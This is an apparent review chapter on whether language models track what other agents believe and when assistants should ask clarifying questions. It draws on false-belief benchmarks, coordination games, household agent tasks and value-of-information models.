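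False beliefs are a further problem for direct perception. An owner who wants tea but has forgotten the rearrangement may walk to the left cupboard exactly as someone who wants coffee would, so an observer can't see the mistake in the walk. In *Book Review*, on Gallagher's *Action and Interaction*, Baggs (2020) recalls that Daniel Dennett proposed testing chimpanzees on false beliefs for much this reason, since a chimpanzee could otherwise predict people by association alone. Many interaction theorists could accept this. According to *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*, they claim that we directly perceive some mental states, such as emotions and intentions, and seldom need to work out the rest.

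That leaves room for a compromise. *Toward an integrative account of social cognition* and Wiltshire and colleagues both favour one in which fast, automatic processes handle most ordinary encounters and slower, deliberate reasoning takes over when something is puzzling. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much each process does, which was most of the original disagreement.

A machine might also infer mental states without an explicit calculation. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models that accept video on a simple world of three rooms, where a closed door could keep one character from seeing what another did. They then trained simple classifiers on the activity of single components inside the models. Many components carried enough information to tell whether a statement about a character's belief was correct, even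 when the belief itself was false. Pushing the activity in the corresponding direction improved the models' answers, so this information played a part in producing them.

This resembles direct perception only loosely, because nobody knows what steps produce the information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the link from such representations to planning is brittle and often depends on explicit prompting. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how human theory of mind works, so it is hard to say how closely a machine's version resembles it.

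For a designer, the most useful part of interaction theory may be its objection to treating social understanding as passive observation. A robot that can't tell whether its owner wants coffee or tea can hold out the coffee jar instead of waiting to see where the owner walks next. Inverse planning can treat the owner's response as another action in Bayes' rule, and that response is far more informative than another step.

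## Can language models tell what another agent knows, and act on it?

An owner who has forgotten that the cupboards changed will walk to the wrong one. To predict this, the robot has to keep what the owner believes separate from what is true. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief tasks, in which someone believes something untrue and the participant has to predict what that person will do. Language models now do well on many of these tasks, but researchers disagree about what this shows.

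### Sally, Anne and the marble

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the best-known version, the Sally-Anne task, in 1985. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Most children get this right from about the age of four, while younger ones tend to say the box. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work, because if she had seen the move, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

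Higher-order versions add beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Sally watches the move through a window without Anne noticing. Sally now knows the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is a second-order question, and some tests for language models go up to fifth order.

### The early dispute

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks and suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 got 93% of Kosinski's tasks right, about as many as a nine-year-old. Under stricter controls, the newer GPT-4 performed like a six- or seven-year-old.

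Tomer Ullman soon showed that trivial changes to the stories could make the models fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so a person who sees only the label should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still said the person would expect chocolate.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with human adults on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did about as well as the adults on Strange Stories, which involve sarcasm, metaphor and white lies. However, *FANToM* (2023), a test built on conversations, notes that models fell short of people in systematic trials, even though they could seem to have some theory of mind in informal ones.

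### Familiar stories and shortcuts

A model could pass these tests without any theory of mind if it had seen the stories in training. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) checked three published tests for such contamination. Some models produced text that matched story patterns, or even whole items, from ToMi, a 2019 test made of computer-generated stories like Sally's. There were no matches for the two newer tests, including *FANToM*. Some models had evidently memorised parts of ToMi, but this doesn't show how much memorisation raised their scores.

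A model can also answer correctly by an easier route than the one the test is meant to measure. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a serious problem for higher-order questions. The paper's method is to go through the people named in a question one at a time and find the latest event that settles what is believed at each step. The number of different events is the question's effective order.

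In the story with the window, Anne's belief about where the marble is depends on the move, while her belief about where Sally thinks it is depends on where it was first placed. Because these beliefs depend on different events, the question really is second-order. If Sally had stayed in the room and openly watched the move, both beliefs would depend on the move alone, and anyone who knew where the marble was could answer the same question.

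You and colleagues applied this measure to the hardest questions in three existing tests. Only 36% of these questions in ToMi, 7% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM had an effective order as high as their wording implied. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a simpler question about fewer people.

They then wrote 1,000 questions without the first kind of shortcut and gave them to four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

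| Model and method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 92 | 62 | 59 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, answering directly | 70 | 33 | 43 | 16 | 22 |
| Average of four models, answering directly | 74 | 45 | 44 | 20 | 22 |
| Average, told to think step by step | 90 | 62 | 50 | 39 | 35 |
| Average, with built-in reasoning on | – | – | – | 61 | 58 |

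The rows are not strictly comparable, because the direct answers cover stories written as prose and as dialogue, while the step-by-step answers cover only prose. Still, reasoning step by step evidently helps a great deal, so the low scores for direct answers understate what these models can do.

People also did badly in a small pilot with three stories, answering only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, though they could not reread the stories. Few conversations require anyone to work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks, so first- and second-order scores are a better measure of a machine's fitness as a partner.

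You and colleagues examined two open-weight models closely and found that their wrong answers were often correct for an easier question. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the last-named person's own belief. In the window story, a model making this error would answer "the box", which is what Sally thinks, instead of what Anne thinks Sally thinks.

Accuracy improved when You and colleagues had each model only list who saw or heard what, and who knew about it, and left a short program to work out the nested beliefs. Even without built-in reasoning, the models' average accuracy rose to 70% at fourth order and 81% at fifth. On a subset for which the researchers supplied correct lists, the program got every question right, as expected, because it applies the same rule that defines the correct answers.

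### Reporting a belief and acting on it

A robot that can answer every question about what its owner knows might still fail to mention that the coffee has moved. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind miss such failures. Literal theory of mind is the ability to report or predict another agent's mental states or behaviour when asked, while functional theory of mind is the ability to act well on such knowledge without being asked.

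Psychologists can usually test people with questions because they expect a person who predicts someone's behaviour to act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models, which often give inconsistent answers about the same situation. They cite the finding from *FANToM* that models did poorly when several types of question depended on the same reasoning.

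To measure functional theory of mind, they compare the rewards an agent gets with those it would have got by playing as well as possible against the same partner:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best possible play. The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its play fell short of the best by 0.97 points a round. Random play would fall short by 1 point on average. If the model had played the move that beat its prediction, it would have fallen short by only 0.05.

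It is less clear that this was a failure of theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its opponent would play next. The model still fell 0.24 points short, while a simple program that learned by trial and error fell only 0.08 short. A player who knows the next move is rock doesn't need to infer anything about the opponent to choose paper. Riemer and colleagues think models have trouble reasoning over the long record of earlier rounds.

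A model can also play well without predicting its opponent's moves well. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played nearly perfectly against the same kind of opponent, although it predicted only 64% of the moves when asked. It did badly in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own.

Models can also identify what a person knows but fail to predict what the person will do. In SimpleToM, a test with short everyday stories, a shopper might pick up a tin of crisps without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. The questions cover whether the shopper knows, what the shopper will do next, and whether that would be reasonable. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the mental state 99% of the time but correctly predicted the behaviour only 29% of the time.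 Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model must often have predicted behaviour as if the person knew what the reader knows.

Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63%. Much of the gap therefore arose because the model did not use information it could supply when asked. Saxena and colleagues tested only fairly small models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, so the gap may be narrower in stronger ones.

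### Choosing the same word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested functional theory of mind with a game rather than a false-belief story. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same list of four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. To do this, they need a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to make it.

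In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which relates to both.
- If the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor should allow for that. The surgeon knows that the tailor knows, and can count on this.
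- If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", which relates to neither.

The instructions state who knows what, so the players don't have to discover it. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such pairs of professions. In each condition, they tried three prompts: one for an immediate answer, one for step-by-step reasoning, and one that told the model to consider what the other player knew. The table shows how often the players agreed on the expected word.

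| Who knows the other's profession | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Nearly 100% | Under 50% |
| One player | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither player | Struggled without the third prompt | About 10–30% with the third prompt, almost none without |

Most models did better in the one-sided condition than two players choosing at random, who would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time. But the better-informed player often chose as if the other knew just as much, which is the mistake the condition was designed to catch. A model playing the tailor reasoned that the surgeon knew its profession, although its instructions said otherwise. When neither player knew the other's profession, most failures came from players choosing a word tied to their own. A model playing a carpenter chose "sawdust" because it was closest to its daily work, and expected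 a stranger to follow "the same logic".

Some models correctly described what everyone knew but still chose the wrong word. Asking models to reason explicitly tended to reduce matches on unexpected words, but only the most capable models then reliably produced the expected match.

Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models handle the game, but they tested only one frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the others were open-weight models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which may have given it an advantage. Each model played each prompt and condition only ten times, so a score of 20% to 30% means two or three wins. Every model played with a copy of itself. The matching tasks in the section on grounding showed that success with a copy doesn't guarantee success with a person, and Rocca and colleagues have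 not yet tested people.

The third condition also has a less obvious answer than the other two. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player works in medicine and choose "stitches". If the surgeon guessed the same way, they would win, but with a different word from the one Rocca and colleagues counted as correct. The one-sided condition is better evidence because the instructions give both players a good reason to choose the same word.

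### Household tasks with few messages

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated homes, where two or more agents have to do tasks such as moving objects and opening cabinets. Each agent has private information, is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, to rule out tasks that were too hard for reasons other than missing information.

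In one task, a picture frame had to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knew which cabinet but couldn't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew where the frame was but couldn't enter that room. Agent 2 could fetch the frame but knew neither fact. Agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone which cabinet to use. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed the cabinet, and agent 2 put the frame on the wrong one. Agent 0 sent the right cabinet number too late.

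Juneja and colleagues measured functional theory of mind by whether the agents achieved all the physical goals, and literal theory of mind by asking the agents at the end of each run what the others knew. They ran every task three times. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs, but on average they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues take this as evidence that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

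The results on the standard half don't fit that reading. The table shows average success in single runs.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
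| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

\* Some runs were missing and counted as failures.

On the standard half, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered belief questions correctly. On average, the four models with complete runs completed 28% of tasks and answered 27% of belief questions correctly. Only o3 showed a clear gap in the direction Juneja and colleagues describe.

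How the hard tasks were produced helps explain the difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples of old ones. For the hard half, 90% of the examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard half. This selects for tasks on which models act badly, but not for difficult belief questions. The belief questions in the hard half seem to have been easier, since models scored 45% on them on average, compared with 19% in the standard half. Because the gap appears only after this selection, it is weak evidence that models generally know more than they can use.

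The score of 0% also sounds worse than it is. If runs were independent, a model that completes 6.7% of them, as Gemini-Pro did, would succeed three times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Requiring three successes adds little to the averages, which already show that every model failed more than 90% of its runs. The sample was also small. Each half contains 150 tasks, but the reported percentages fit results from only 40.

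The models are still not good at the tasks. Even the best one failed more than half of its runs on the standard half of the tasks, which agents had completed when they shared all the information.

### Treating private knowledge as shared

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 of them to poor tracking or sharing of knowledge. Several kinds of mistake recurred:

- An agent kept a crucial fact to itself until a partner had acted on a wrong guess, as with the picture frame.
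- An agent finished its part of a task but didn't tell the partner who needed to know.
- An agent spent its few messages on something unimportant or on a partner it couldn't reach. One tried the same blocked partner twice.
- An agent asked a partner to work in a room that the partner could not enter.
- An agent with a private goal announced it at once, so its partners could block it.

The first two resemble the mistakes in the word game and in SimpleToM. In each case, the model acts as if others know what it knows. People make this mistake too, but a partner that often makes it will fail to warn its owner about things only it has noticed.

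This explanation may not fit every failure on the list. In one run, an agent opened a fridge, as the task required, but told nobody. The score depended only on physical goals, so the agent's silence alone cannot have made the run fail. An agent that sends a fact too late may also have understood that its partner needed it, but planned badly.

In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 failures that other researchers had labelled as misalignment between AI agents working in teams on tasks such as programming. Only 39 could be turned into a clear question about what one agent knew or intended and what another should therefore have done. The rest involved other faults or were too ambiguous. The share of such failures should be higher in Juneja and colleagues' tasks, which were designed to depend on knowledge of partners, but poor teamwork alone is not evidence of a poor theory of mind.

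### Models that act as well as they answer

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general gap between knowing and acting. In it, models had to create beliefs in other characters by moving people and objects, without talking to the characters. For instance, a model could make Liam wrongly believe that a file is in the break room by letting him see it there, sending him out and then moving the file.

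GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and did better than the 40 human participants, though its performance varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants used a visual drag-and-drop version of the task. On tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5's success rates for acting and for answering questions about matching stories were not significantly different, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at acting than at answering.

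*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used rock-paper-scissors, but with opponents who adapted to the player at different levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted to these opponents better than people did. In a second game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned less.

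GPT-4.1 caught up when Sohail and colleagues had it predict the employer's choice before each move. The same prompt also raised Gemini's earnings, although Gemini predicted the employer's choices worse than chance. GPT-4.1's improvement looks like literal theory of mind becoming functional, but higher earnings in such a game don't prove that a model understands its opponent better.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026), however, found that telling 16 vision-language models to reason about a partner's mind at a given level had no reliable effect on how they behaved. Most failed to give coherent nonverbal signals, and their partners failed to act on the signals they did get. All of these experiments on whether models act on what another agent knows used models older than GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models may do better.

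Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. In the study by Slater and colleagues, the model controlled every event and the other characters did nothing on their own. In the games, it faced a single opponent and saw the result of every round. Each agent in *EnactToM* had only part of the information and had to decide whom to tell before it was too late. This is closer to what a household robot would face with a family.

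## When should a machine ask what a person wants?

A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants can ask, or try to infer it from what the owner does. AI assistants seldom ask, as the section on grounding showed. But a robot that asked about everything would be a nuisance, so it needs a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption.

### Ambiguous requests, missing details and changes of mind

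If the owner says "Put the glasses away" when wine glasses and reading glasses are on the table, the request is ambiguous, and the robot has to choose between two readings. "Order more coffee" has only one sensible reading, but it is underspecified because it doesn't say how much, which kind or what price would be too high. The owner may also change their mind. If they ask for four bags and later say "Actually, make it two", both instructions are clear, but the robot has to remember that only the later one still holds.

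*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request leaves open which task the person has in mind, while an underspecified one makes the task clear but leaves out something needed to do it. Many other studies call both kinds ambiguous.

A missing detail is harder to notice than two competing readings. Anyone who knows both meanings of "glasses" and looks at the table will see the ambiguity. Nothing in "Order more coffee" shows that a quantity is missing, so the robot has to know that an order needs one and check for it. The robot can also set a quantity without noticing, for example by leaving the shop's order form at one bag. The owner may not notice either because, as *QuestBench* (2025) points out, users may not know what information a model lacks. Huang and colleagues add that an early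 assumption affects every later step and may become apparent only in the final result.

Language models also seem to be bad at noticing absences. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document alongside an edited one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reports that models on this test scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions, but that their scores fell by an average of 57% on omissions. It also cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. The models in *AbsenceBench* are now old, and finding deleted text is not quite the same as noticing that an order lacks a quantity. But noticing the missing quantity should be harder, since the robot has no complete order to compare it with.

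Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They removed or blurred details in questions from three benchmarks, for instance by changing "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers", and graded the agents' reports against the complete original questions. The agents often filled the gaps with assumptions from their training instead of asking. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations supported the reports' claims about as often as before, so a reader could check every citation without discovering that the agent had answered a different question.

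Models do better when a researcher asks them outright whether something is missing. Huang and colleagues wrote logic puzzles that lacked up to four facts, and models said nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified exactly those two facts in more than 40% of the puzzles. When models could ask for facts one at a time, they often stopped asking before they had enough to reach an answer.

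### The value of a question

Suppose the robot estimates that the owner probably means the wine glasses, and assigns this reading probability p. Putting away the right glasses is worth 1, and putting away the wrong ones is worth −1. Asking a question subtracts c because it interrupts the owner, who always answers correctly.

If the robot acts at once, it can expect p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If it asks first, it always gets the right glasses, so it can expect 1 − c. Asking is better when 1 − c is greater than 2p − 1, which means:

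c < 2(1 − p)

When p is 0.7, the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.6. When p is 0.95, it should ask only if the penalty is less than 0.1. With a penalty of 0.3, it should therefore ask in the first case but not in the second.

The threshold is the probability of a mistake, 1 − p, multiplied by the loss from a mistake. Here that loss is 2, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 1. If the task were to throw out some papers, a mistake might lose 10. The threshold at p = 0.95 would then be 0.5, so if asking loses 0.3, the robot should ask even though it is almost sure. Overstepping a limit can do just as much harm, yet *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents ask few questions when a task leaves its constraints unclear. It advises users to say, for example, whether permission to read a report includes permission to open the records behind it.

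Easy corrections have the opposite effect. If d is the total trouble of correcting a mistake, the threshold becomes d(1 − p). When a correction is no more trouble than a question, the robot should always act first, because asking takes trouble every time and a correction is needed only when the robot is wrong.

Decision theorists call what an answer is worth the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it in a form close to this:

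V(a) = E[max E(U(y) | o)] − max E(U(y))

Here a is the question, o is the answer, y is an outcome the assistant could produce, and U(y) is what that outcome is worth to the user. Each "max" picks the best outcome given what the assistant knows at that point, and the outer E averages over the possible answers. In the glasses example, V is 1 − (2p − 1), which is again 2(1 − p).

By this definition, a question is worth asking only if the answer could improve what the assistant does. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant doesn't know what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the wood is probably worth more than asking about the food, even if the assistant is equally unsure about both.

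Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this calculation during a conversation. A language model lists things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and the assistant asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking. In a test of planning household tasks for simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences. Another assistant, trained to ask clarifying questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

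The new assistant did about 6 points better than one that always asked. Good timing can't fully explain this gain. The assistant also picked the best of several candidate actions, which may account for some of it. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often found that asking first wasn't worthwhile. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

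### Scoring the whole conversation

A model can ask a sensible question and still handle the conversation badly, for example by asking four more after it has the answer. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduce RegretBench, which scores the conversation as a whole. Each test starts with a question such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", which could refer to several forts. A simulated user has one of them in mind and will answer up to five questions. The score, or return, is:

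R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. C is a deduction for each token the model produces, and P is a penalty for unhelpful questions and for failing to stop. Ta and colleagues left out questions with one dominant meaning, such as "What is Neymar known for?", for which p would be close to 1.

They tested 16 models or versions of models with a cooperative user, including these five:

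| Model | Found the right meaning | Average questions | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.0 | 0.27 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Llama needed nearly twice as many questions. K2-V2 almost never asked and was usually wrong. K2Think V2 asked about twice as many questions as Llama, but its token charge was 21 times Llama's, so most of its very poor score reflects how much text it produced rather than how much trouble it gave the user.

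Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a reference strategy that chooses its questions from the list of possible meanings. Even Gemini achieved less than half of this strategy's improvement over answering immediately. On 377 shopping requests where users had left out preferences such as their budget, none of the three models tested did noticeably better than an immediate guess, and one did much worse. These requests are closer to "Order more coffee" than to "Put the glasses away", so the result fits the idea that missing details are the harder problem.

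### When people answer badly or lose patience

The formula for the glasses assumes that the owner always answers correctly. If only a fraction q of answers are usable and the rest give the robot no information, the threshold falls to 2q(1 − p). With p at 0.7 and q at 0.5, it drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Wrong answers can make a question worthless. If the owner's answers are right 90% of the time and the robot is already 95% sure, no answer should change what it does.

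Ta and colleagues tested two models with simulated users who cooperated, gave vague answers or contradicted themselves. Qwen 3.5 Flash's return fell from 0.57 with cooperative users to 0.43 with vague ones and 0.40 with contradictory ones. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 0.56 to 0.53 and 0.49. Vague or contradictory answers mainly made Llama's conversations longer, and it still found the right meaning about 77% of the time with all three kinds of user.

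If the owner might walk away after two questions, the robot should start with the most valuable ones. Telling a model to ask questions is not enough to teach it this judgment. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training can improve a model's judgment of when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of underspecified instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95% of the time overall. These figures imply that it asked needlessly about at least 16% of the complete instructions.

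Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request for an image. A second model played a user who knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details it included in its final description. One version trained with users who answered every question, and another with users who could stop at any point.

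With one question allowed for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the version trained with patient users recovered 78%. When they couldn't ask anything, both recovered about 14%, so the gain came from better questions, not better guesses. Training with impatient users had no clear benefit over training with patient ones, even when the simulated users were impatient. In that case, the version trained with impatient users recovered 66% of the details and the version trained with patient users recovered 69%. Both trained versions recovered less when they could decide when to stop, because they asked too few questions.

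The researchers therefore tested the version trained with patient users on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a person saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. People gave an average of 2.8 answers with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions still brought the image closer to the photograph, improving it by 0.016 on a similarity scale compared with 0.009, though both gains are small. Rounds averaged 440 seconds with the trained assistant and 534 with the untrained one, even though the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers. People may have stopped earlier because they were satisfied or because long questions are tiring.

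### People who don't yet know what they want

The people in that experiment could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they were trying to get. Someone who asks for "a nice picture for the hall" may not have a definite preference yet, so the robot can't sensibly assign a probability to what they want. If it asks them directly about colours, they might give an answer and then change their mind when they see the picture.

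Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 of these, the final version contained information missing from the first, most often about scope, such as a period or place. The researchers may have worked out what they needed by reading the answer, or may have forgotten to mention it. Either way, the agent's first answer led them to add the missing information, as a clarifying question would. When a person is undecided, a rough draft that is easy to change may work better than a list of questions.

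### Making use of the answer

Asking a clarifying question helps only if the model can use the answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two models on conversations about company accounts. If a user asks for a product's net sales and the table covers two years, the model should ask which year. After training, Llama 3 8B asked on 68% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen2.5 7B on 71%, up from almost none. But when they asked, Llama reached the right final answer only 28% of the time and Qwen only 18%.

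Su and Healey conclude that answering after a clarification is now the main bottleneck, but their figures don't isolate it completely. A model that asked the wrong question got no useful reply, so its mistake in asking also counted as a failure to answer. The models were also poor at the accounts themselves. On turns that needed no clarification, only 38% and 36% of their answers were right.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from four newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In its 423 conversations, a simulated user reveals the requirements of a task one at a time. The researchers trained a classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether a requirement was still missing, and made the model ask whenever it detected one. They compared this with asking at random moments and with perfect timing, based on the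 true state of the conversation. They also tried a recap, which repeated everything the user had said, just before the model gave its final answer. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Granite 4.1 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model left to itself | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Questions at random moments | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Questions timed by the classifier | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
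| Questions timed perfectly | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Recap before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |

Badly timed questions did real harm, but perfect timing improved on the classifier by at most 8 points, and Qwen did worse with perfect timing than with its own. The recap helped Qwen and Granite far more than well-timed questions did, even though it contained no new information, so the models must have been failing to use what the user had already said.

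When the models had to keep asking until the user had nothing left to reveal, their success rates ranged from 72% to 92%, and every model did better than it had with perfect timing. A real assistant could not follow this rule exactly, because it doesn't know how much a person has left to say.

### Keeping up with a change of mind

Losing track is a particular danger when some of what the user said no longer applies. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Intent-Eval, a benchmark of 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and the use of software tools. In one task, a user gives the details of a purchase over several messages, including that it is for four bags, and the correct total is $300. In some versions, the user then suggests two bags instead. The correct total becomes $150 if the user goes on to accept this change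 and stays at $300 if the user rejects it. Another version adds two questions about the existing requirement without proposing any change.

Eight models averaged 92% accuracy when they got the whole task in one message. The first column of figures below shows their average accuracy when the same task came in pieces. The other two columns show the accuracy of four mostly smaller models before and after the training described below.

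| What the user did | Eight models | Four models, before training | Four models, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the task in pieces | 55.4% | 46.1% | 59.4% |
| Also asked about a requirement | 51.0% | 42.7% | 55.6% |
| Proposed a change and accepted it | 49.9% | 41.0% | 50.9% |
| Proposed a change and rejected it | 47.4% | 31.5% | 38.6% |

The eight models scored 5.5 points lower after an accepted change and 8.1 points lower after a rejected one, even though a rejected change leaves the task as it was. Merely discussing a requirement lowered scores by 4.4 points, so more than half of each drop may have little to do with the change itself. The drop after a rejected change ranged from 2.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 18.6 for Qwen3-8B.

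Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. They looked at tasks that models got right without the proposal and wrong with it. After a rejection, 60% of these wrong answers contained the rejected content. After an acceptance, 31% contained the old requirement. The explanation therefore fits rejected changes better than accepted ones. Repetition lowered accuracy further. In tests of four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered it by 20.8 points, while four rounds of harmless clarification lowered it by 8.1.

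The training method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives one message stating only the current task, which is "two bags" if a change was accepted and "four bags" if it was rejected. The student receives the whole conversation and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities at each point in that answer closer to the teacher's. After training, the student works from the conversation alone.

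This raised accuracy by an average of 10.81 points across four models and four kinds of task, 3.73 points more than ordinary training on example answers. It helped least with the problem that inspired it. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points when the user revealed the task in pieces, but by only 7.1 points after the user rejected a change, where ordinary training did slightly better. The accuracy gap between the two situations therefore grew from 14.6 points to 20.9. The students mainly became better at assembling a task from scattered messages, and were still misled by suggestions the user had turned down.

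## What do gaze, gesture and timing contribute?

An owner who wants two bags of coffee instead of four can say so or hold up two fingers. People also use their eyes, hands and voices to add to what they say. If the owner says "Put the glasses away" while pointing at the reading glasses, the robot can tell which kind of glasses the owner means. A glance at them might also have been enough. When the robot explains where it will put them, the owner can nod or say "mm hm" to show understanding, which is part of how partners ground what they say.

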